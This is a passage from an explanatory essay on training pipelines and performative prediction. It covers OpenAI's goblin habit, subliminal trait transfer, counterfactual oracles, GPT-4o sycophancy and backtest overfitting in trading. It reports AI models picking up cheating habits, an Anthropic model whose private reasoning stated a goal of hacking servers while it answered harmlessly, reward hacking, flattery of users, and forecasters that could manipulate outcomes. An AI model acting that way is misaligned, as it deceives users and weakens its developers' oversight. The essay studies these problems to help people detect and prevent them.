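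OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model used "goblin" and "gremlin" even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with that personality. As a stopgap, the company told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

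The training software in this case only scored answers and adjusted weights, but the habit still reached the public through the models. User complaints prompted the first investigation, and a fully isolated pipeline would not have received them.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

People can filter out mentions of goblins because the word is easy to see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to the trait. Such filtering can miss traits passed on this way.

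van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model to love, say, pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded any output that was not a correctly formatted list. A "student", which began as a copy of the same base model, trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. A control student trained on lists from a teacher with no special preference.

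In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the trait. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The effect was inconsistent. Students of teachers that loved dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers did, and one of the three models, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect. The training also damaged one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose share of valid answers in the animal tests fell from about 99% to about 50%.

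The original explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize, relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A simplified version shows why the subject of the data might not matter. Suppose both models start at weights θ₀ and the teacher moves to θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

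δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|²

This is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject either moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or has no effect. Moving in that direction doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait, because δ may contain many other changes. If the student starts with different weights, the argument no longer applies.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters in small models with public training histories. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

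| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

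Using models with different base models therefore greatly weakens the transfer but does not always prevent it. Cloud and colleagues had found that a preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Researchers also dispute which training methods allow this transfer. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits the directions in which the weights can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model trained under Qwen's default instructions named wolves in 50.4% of answers under those instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

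Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named cats 87% of the time at the lowest rank and 3% when all its weights could change. Training all the weights did transfer the preference when there were far more lists. Developers often penalize changes to the weights to keep a model close to its original behavior. These penalties also strengthened transfer, so the effect isn't peculiar to LoRA.

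In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a harmful habit, cheating at chess, from a teacher model to its students. They steered the teacher to cheat, for example by overwriting the board, and trained the students on lists of numbers it produced. To strengthen the effect, they also gave the students the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next pieces of text at each point. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers.

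Even a model that only scores another model's outputs can pass on some of its preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write groups of eight lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model with a favorite animal scored each list, and training pushed the student toward the lists that scored well within their group. The student saw nothing the judge had written, but in 17 of 48 settings its preferences still shifted detectably toward the judge's favorite animal. The shifts were tiny, and a typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

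For a confined optimizer, how these shifts are passed on matters more than how large they are. The judge is a narrow upstream optimizer that can only return a number, but its scores can carry more than the quality its designers meant to measure. The same judge may score millions of outputs, though nobody has shown that such small effects add up to anything dangerous.

### Observed habits and inferred goals

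Researchers have observed models' words, stated preferences, rates of cheating, and choices in invented scenarios. The claim that a model has a stable hidden goal is an inference from such behavior. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall during training, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues supported "move right" instead, but they still compared two descriptions of the agent's behavior, whereas a learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense is part of the network's inner workings.

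In one sample, the Anthropic model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to hack the company's servers, then gave the user a harmless-sounding answer. This is much stronger evidence of a goal than a stray mention of goblins. But a language model can describe a malicious plan without pursuing it in other settings, and this one behaved normally in conversation. That suggests a habit tied to certain contexts, although a deceptive agent would also behave well where it expected checks. The researchers, quoted by CyberScoop, said only that their results gave "some support" to the concern that models that learn to reward hack may develop reward-related goals.

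The student that named wolves only under particular instructions is even less like an agent with a goal, because a goal would not disappear when the instructions changed.

Researchers can also deliberately build a hidden objective into a model. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers and to hide this, and four teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released their own version for others to practice on in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Such models help test detection methods, but they do not show that ordinary training produces hidden objectives.

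A fix is more likely to last when the defect is a habit than when it is a goal, because an agent acting out of habit does not look for a way around the fix. If the heating agent has merely learned to warm one radiator, a rule against doing so solves the problem. If it is pursuing high readings, it may respond to the rule by asking the caretaker to put a lamp next to the thermometer, and it might also have a reason to hide what it is doing. A habit can still cause serious harm, as the hot-water controller's would.

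### Correcting a defect before the next model inherits it

Developers have already found and reduced many defects of this kind. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward and developed new auditing tools in the process. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) presents one tool that finds unintended habits in a finished model and another that traces them to specific training data. The paper applies these tools to models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, and describes habits such as rejecting true facts that appear in a particular question format. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests in which its earlier models resorted to blackmail.

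Subliminal learning also has possible countermeasures. The simplest is to use a teacher and a student from different model families, though this helps less when the student is trained on ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe cases in which a student picked up a preference from a teacher in another family through filtered answers to everyday instructions, apparently because subtle traces of the preference remained. People and AI judges could often spot those traces by reading the data.

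Developers may also be able to predict which traits will transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits researchers could not induce by directly adjusting a model's internal activity also failed to transfer through training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) surveys methods for finding suspicious parts of a dataset. It also covers a method that combines several datasets so that a trait found in only a few of them does not show in the model's behavior, though this does not prevent the model from learning the trait.

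Confinement leaves time for these checks before release. The coin experiment shows that a little well-chosen variety in training can remove a defect that would be hard to correct case by case.

However, a company may start training a successor before it finishes the diagnosis. If it takes five months to trace a habit and starts its next model after three, that model can inherit the habit. The company can then stop and retrain, at considerable cost, or add an instruction, as OpenAI did. An instruction was enough for goblins, but it would be a weaker safeguard against a tendency to cheat, and it would protect only the products that included it.

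Goblins were also unusually easy to investigate, because staff could search for the word. If an AI system that helps build its successor tended to write slightly weak safety tests, the problem would be harder to find, because no single test would look wrong and weak tests are less likely to reveal it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that training a student model on the outputs of a model practiced at cheating made the student cheat more too, so the tendency could outlast the model that started it. To catch it, engineers would need to run tests from a source without the same defect, such as people or an unrelated model, before the first model's work entered the second model's training data.

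## Predictions and retraining as routes back into the world

A pipeline can affect the world even if it only outputs a number. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecasts of bank runs, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that a bank cannot pay them all. The system is an oracle, since it only answers questions, but the bank's customers read the newspaper. If the forecast for their bank is below 30%, they stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 98%.

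A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, and a forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. An event can have two self-consistent forecasts. For example, publishing a forecast of 5% might lead to a 5% chance of the event, and publishing 98% to a 98% chance, while publishing any other number would lead to a chance different from the one forecast.

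### Why accuracy can favor the run

A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, where a lower score is better. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. When q is fixed, a forecaster can reduce only the first term and does best by reporting p = q. A scoring rule that makes the honest report the single best one is called strictly proper.

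When the forecast affects q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable. In the bank example, the expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for a forecast of 98%. If the newspaper selects forecasters for accuracy, it will favor one that causes the run.

Both of those forecasts are honest, but if the chance of a run responds more gradually to the forecast, a false forecast can score best. Suppose the chance is 30% when the forecast is 30%, and each one-point change in the forecast moves the chance by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The honest forecast of 30% has an expected error of 0.210. A forecast of 20% lowers the true chance to 27.5% and the expected error to 0.205, so the forecaster scores better by understating the danger.

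Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the usual case. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also show that, for a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here that limit is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, which is exactly the gap between the 20% forecast and the 27.5% true chance.

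A different scoring rule can make this gap as small as the designers like for questions with two possible outcomes. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously between, say, forecasts near 50% and forecasts near 67%, so training would largely neglect accuracy in part of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the gap as small as the designers like for questions with three or more outcomes.

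### Having influence and using it

A predictor that could score better by causing a run will not necessarily learn to do so. Ordinary training treats each recorded outcome as fixed and moves the forecast toward it. If the system forecasts 5% and runs then occur 5% of the time, nothing in the training pushes it toward 98%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts without favoring one self-consistent answer over another. The answer the system reaches depends on where it starts. A system that first forecasts 10% will settle at 5%, while one that first forecasts 40% will settle at 98% and cause runs without any incentive to do so.

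The incentive starts to matter when somebody compares forecasters by their results. Suppose the newspaper tries one system that always forecasts a 5% chance of a run and another that always forecasts 98%, each on 400 similar banks. The second will have the better record about 99% of the time, so an editor who looked only at accuracy would almost always keep it, even though about 392 of its banks will have suffered runs.

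*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone intending it. Another is internal search, in which the predictor considers several answers and picks the one it expects to score best. A predictor trained only on historical data might also generalize badly once it is in use and can tell that its answers affect events.

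### Changing the question, the answer or the score

Some proposed remedies try to remove the incentive while keeping the oracle useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

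R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if not, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A hidden answer cannot affect F, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its forecast.

The chance of an event when no forecast is published may be the wrong thing to know. Suppose the chance of a run is 35% if the newspaper publishes no forecast. The counterfactual oracle will answer 35%, the newspaper will print it, and the chance will jump to 98%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a milder version of this error when they trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly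 what companies would earn without a published forecast, but it stayed wrong about what they earned with one. For the company in this example, only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published.

The design also needs an automatic scoring process that the oracle cannot manipulate, and an outcome that the process can measure. After hiding an answer, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate that people will read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if 1% are hidden, it takes about a hundred questions to produce each training example.

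Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This is meant to stop a very capable system from writing a message that persuades someone to release it. The oracle must care only about its reward for the current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones. Two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer could also split a dangerous message between them. But one bit is enough to start a bank run if the question is "Will there be a run?" and the newspaper prints "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limit and advise against questions where naming an outcome can make it likely.

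Hudson's remedy applies when a decision-maker asks what would happen under each available option. Suppose a firm must choose between plan A, with a 50% chance of success, and plan B, with a 25% chance. The firm scores its predictor by the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, so higher scores are better. If the predictor reports honestly, the firm chooses A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for A, the firm chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

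Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and scores each by how much it beats the others' average. If one of two predictors lies about plan A, the other can tell the truth. A firm that goes by the more favorable forecast for each plan then chooses A, and the liar expects to lose by 0.22. A predictor gains nothing by steering the firm to a more predictable plan, because that raises both predictors' raw scores equally. In small simulations, training on the relative score prevented manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The method also suits a single decision-maker with a list of options better than a newspaper whose readers all decide for themselves.

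Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because their premise, that nobody learns the answer, is false as soon as somebody reads it. Heitzig's alternative accepts that answers influence people and tries to leave the oracle no choice about which answer to give. The oracle reports a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. It starts with the probability that would hold if it gave no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result from announcing any value or combination of values already in the set, and repeats this step until nothing new appears.

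In the bank example, the chance is 35% if the oracle gives no answer and 98% if it announces 35%. If announcing both numbers also leads to 98%, the set is complete, and the oracle can report "between 35% and 98%". If the chance without a forecast were 20%, announcing 20% would lower it to 5%, and the report would be "between 5% and 20%". The oracle has not chosen a preferred answer in either case, but the first report would still start a run. A variant adds every self-consistent answer to the set. In Heitzig's example of a startup whose prospects depend on the forecast, this gives a range from 10% to 90%, which is neutral but hardly helps the founder. Both versions need good estimates of how people would react to answers that the oracle never gives, and nobody can check those estimates against events.

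### Training and selecting on fixed data

In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues try to address the problem through the training procedure. The predictor is trained to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a fixed data set and a starting assumption. Developers choose between saved versions only by their performance on the same data. They may record what happens after release and include it in the data for a later predictor, but the current one is not rewarded or penalized for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested.

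A disinterested predictor can still forecast its own influence. In the bank example, it would separately estimate how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes 5% and if it publishes 98%. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then chooses which number to publish. This is still a choice between a run and no run, but people can audit the code and the written criteria it uses. One suggested criterion is lower predicted harm, which would select 5%. Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as another. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 35%, that rule would publish a range that causes the run, so a rule that leaves no discretion may be less safe than an openly stated preference for avoiding harm.

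Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on how often training could produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan required 20 false safety judgments, and a random predictor made each one independently 10% of the time, R would be 10⁻²⁰. But errors in a neural network often share a cause, so one misunderstanding could produce all 20. The argument for a small C is that training on fixed data never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem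 assumes a limit on C, and Bengio and colleagues offer plausibility arguments, not measurements, that both numbers are small.

The most serious doubt is that training could give the predictor an objective of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues described. On historical data, a network that tries to match the record and one that tries to minimize its error by any means get the same score, because neither can change the past. The second might behave differently once people act on its answers. It could, for example, overstate the chance of a run after a 5% forecast so that the scaffold publishes 98%. Bengio and colleagues reply that such behavior is rare among predictors with any given loss and that nothing in training favors it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, and it must express its reasoning as statements and estimate their probabilities. They concede that an optimizer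 could still exist in parts of the network that those statements do not reflect.

The reply is stronger for a disinterested predictor than for an agent trained to reach goals. CoinRun's agents learned the wrong goal after training that rewarded them for reaching a coin. A disinterested predictor isn't rewarded for bringing anything about, so it is less likely to learn a goal of influencing events, though it still could. The bound is also meant for harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it offers little protection against a bank run that one moderately wrong forecast could start.

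Another objection is that the surrounding system can restore the incentive. Suppose the newspaper buys forecasts from three firms that each train and select their predictors only on fixed data, and every year it renews its contract with the firm that had the best published record. The newspaper is now selecting forecasters by what happens after release, although none of the firms has broken the rule. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection within training, but a developer cannot easily impose the ban on its customers. Their proof does not cover the safety of agents built around the predictor or of several interacting predictors.

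Fixed data may also contain the effects of earlier predictors, just as the heating firm's winter records reflect its own controllers.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyze what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. Let θ be the model's settings, z a data point, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss, or error, of a model with settings θ on that point. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model. Each retraining computes

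θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here t counts the rounds and E is the average. The developer finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how sensitive the world is to the model. When the settings change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, where the shift is the smallest average distance the old data would have to move to become the new data. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps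 below one.

Suppose a lender forecasts the default rate for a group of borrowers and charges more interest when the forecast is higher, which makes default more likely. The actual default rate is 4% plus half the forecast. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. A first forecast of 4% produces defaults of 6%. The lender retrains and forecasts 6%, which produces defaults of 7%. The next forecast, 7%, produces 7.5%, and within a few more rounds the forecasts settle at 8%.

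The stable model is accurate, but half of the defaults it predicts would not have happened if it had forecast zero. Retraining does not reward higher defaults. It raises the forecasts to fit rising defaults in the data, and an audit of the forecasts against outcomes would find nothing wrong. In this case a forecaster that exploited its influence would do less harm. By falsely predicting no defaults, it would cut the actual rate to 4% and its expected squared error from 0.074 to 0.040. The incentive to reduce error favors the more predictable outcome, which is sometimes the better one.

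If people respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts delays, so that the actual delay is 66 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast. Here ε is 1.2, so the condition fails. A forecast of 30 minutes would come true. But a first forecast of 20 produces a delay of 42, retraining on that delay gives a forecast of 42, which produces a delay of 15.6, and the swings keep growing.

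*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. If the app trains on the two latest rounds together, its forecasts run 20, 42, 28.8, 23.5, 34.6, 31.1 and approach 30.

Meeting the condition guarantees convergence, but some systems settle without meeting it. The bank forecasts do not meet it, because public reaction jumps at 30% and no finite ε can describe the jump, but they still settle at 5% or 98%. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped. Neural networks generally lack the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines the shift in the data by a network's predictions instead of its weights. This makes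 sense because networks that make the same predictions affect people in the same way, even if their weights differ.

### Training setups that reveal an incentive

Whether training exploits a model's influence can depend on a seemingly unrelated technical choice. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the distribution of their own future data. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would tend to learn that behavior given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

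They built simple tests in which a learner should ignore such an incentive. In one, it repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have a total expected squared error of 2 per round. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes all the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

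Plain training almost never found this trick, because a prediction's benefit arrives one round later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learner's settings. It trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The measure of performance stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often adopted the trick. Those that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors at the next comparison, so they were copied more often.

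Looking only one step ahead did not always hide the incentive. In another test, an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the immediate reward by half a point and lowered the next one by a full point, so an agent that optimized only its immediate reward should have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation, even when it compared the agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation is correlated with higher rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made the same mistake without a population, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

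Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the drift. Because the recommendations' influence on readers was built into the simulation, the results cannot show how large the effect is on a real news site.

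The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change a learner causes benefits another learner instead. This reduced bad behavior in the simple tests to nearly the level of plain training, but it did not work in the news simulation.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, for example through flattery that makes an answer look better without improving it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

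ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users when OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. OpenAI finished the release the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong, and they changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate each response. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the total reward is the main signal plus w times the share of users who give a thumbs-up. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering one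 scores 7 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. Training favors the flattering answer once w exceeds about 6.7.

The checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but they did not measure sycophancy. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model, but trial users can like flattery for the same reason that other users give it a thumbs-up. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users seemed to like it.

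OpenAI has established what it changed, what its tests found, and that the model behaved badly enough for the company to withdraw the update. Its explanation of the cause, which it called an "early assessment", is an inference. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part" when combined with the others. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI could train the same update without them and compare the two models. Neither statement reports such a test.

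The case is also better evidence that user feedback can distort a model's behavior than that a model will learn to influence its users. OpenAI used user ratings in training, and the resulting model was too eager to please. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the model had learned to change its users so that they would give better ratings later, which is the effect Krueger and colleagues were testing for. The flattery could have arisen simply because user approval was a poor proxy for good advice.

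Contact with users also exposed the problem within days, and staff could act on what they saw without using it as a reward. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This may well reduce flattery, since people can come to regret advice they liked at first. But if the company trains on satisfaction measured over months, a model could also raise its reward by gradually changing what its users want. Training on ratings of single answers gives it much less opportunity to do that.

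## Trading and pricing strategies developed before they meet the market

Investment funds have used upstream optimizers for decades. Software searches stored prices for trading rules that would have made money, and it cannot buy or sell anything while it searches. The fund then uses the best rule to trade in a live market. Finance therefore has a long record of how rules found by confined searches behave in use, including how they interact when many are in use at once.

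### From old prices to live trades

A trading strategy usually goes through a search, a backtest and approval before it trades live. A simple strategy is to own a stock whenever its average price over the past m days is above its average over the past n days, where m is smaller than n. The search tries many pairs of m and n, and the backtest uses historical prices to calculate how much each version would have made or lost. If managers trust the best result, they set aside money for the strategy. It then trades, often through a separate program that splits its orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

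The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which compares profit with its variability:

Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe investment, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.25 × √12, or about 0.87.

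A backtest normally assumes that the strategy's trades would barely have moved prices, which is reasonable for a small fund trading alone. Suppose a strategy buys stocks that it expects to rise by 1%, and one fund's purchases push their prices up by 0.05%. The fund still gets most of the expected gain. If twenty funds buy the same stocks at the same moment, they push prices up by 1% and no gain is left. A popular strategy is therefore performative in the same way as a published forecast, because acting on the prediction changes the outcome. A backtest misses this effect because the old prices don't reflect the trades of everyone who later finds the same rule in the same data.

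### How a worthless strategy gets an excellent record

Even if nobody's trades moved prices, the best backtest would still exaggerate. It is the same selection error that AutoML makes, but markets make it worse, because real patterns in prices are weak and competition weakens them further. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of several worthless strategies will look. With N independent strategies that have no skill and y years of data, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one is below

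√(2 ln N / y)

and usually not far below. With one year of data, ten worthless strategies are enough to produce an expected best ratio of 1.57. With five years, a researcher who tries more than about 45 should expect to find one with a ratio of at least 1. A rule with seven on/off settings already has 128 versions.

An investor who sees only the winning strategy cannot correct for this without knowing how many strategies lost. Bailey and colleagues compare showing only the winner to an old fraud. A swindler emails 1,024 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row.

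The same four researchers propose a way to measure the problem in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014). They define this probability as the chance that the strategy with the best record on one part of the data will rank below the median on the rest. Suppose a fund has tested three strategies over four years, with these profits in thousands of dollars:

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
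|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Strategy A has the highest total. The fund can test whether that is meaningful by choosing a winner on two of the years and checking it on the other two. There are six ways to pick the two years. In the three that include year 1, A wins and then comes last in the remaining years. In the other three, B wins and then comes second. The winner falls below the median in three cases out of six, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 50%. A strategy chosen at random would finish last only a third of the time, so picking the best record is worse here than ignoring the records.

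The full method does the same with more strategies and more blocks of time. Sixteen blocks can be split in half in 12,870 ways. Bailey and colleagues tried it on about four years of random daily prices, generated to contain no pattern. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day it bought or sold, how long it held, the loss at which it closed the trade, and whether it bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other 8,799 versions put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%, but the full method estimated a 55% probability of overfitting. When they added a real effect to the first five days of each month, the best version's ratio was similar, at 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

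The measure will be too low if researchers leave failed attempts out of the table. It can be high when all the strategies are good and perform about equally well, because their ranking is then mostly luck. It also cannot detect a backtest that assumes unrealistically low trading costs. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for strategies with a low probability of overfitting, since the search would then exploit that measure too.

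Holding out some years of data for testing is less useful here than in AutoML because market history is public, and anyone designing a strategy already knows roughly which years contained a crash. Live trading provides data that nobody has seen, but slowly. After y years, an estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years of trading before its record is two standard deviations above zero. Direct contact with the market would eventually correct an overfitted strategy, but investors' money would be at risk for several years first.

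### August 2007: separate searches, similar holdings

During the week of August 6, 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost money at a rate that was practically impossible according to their models. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described 25-standard-deviation moves on several days in a row. The losses fell almost entirely on quantitative funds, which choose stocks by computer, and especially on "market-neutral" funds, which buy some stocks and bet against an equal value of others so that a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on their returns. The wider stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the worst of the losses began.

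The funds did not publish their holdings, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, built a simple strategy of the same general kind and calculated how it would have done. Each day, the weight it gives to stock i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄) / N

where Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day, R̄ is the average return of all the stocks, and N is the number of stocks. A negative weight is a bet that the stock will fall. If three stocks moved by +4%, +1% and −2% yesterday, the average is +1%, so the strategy bets against the first, ignores the second, and buys the same amount of the third. It makes money if yesterday's extremes partly reverse. It loses if they continue, which can happen when someone is selling a large portfolio over several days. That makes it a useful instrument for detecting such a sale.

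Khandani and Lo also had to account for borrowing. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into the same opportunities. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have needed about $8 of positions for every $1 of its own capital, instead of $2. The larger positions would have multiplied both gains and losses by four.

| Day in August 2007 | Return with $2 of positions per $1 | Return with $8 of positions per $1 |
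|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

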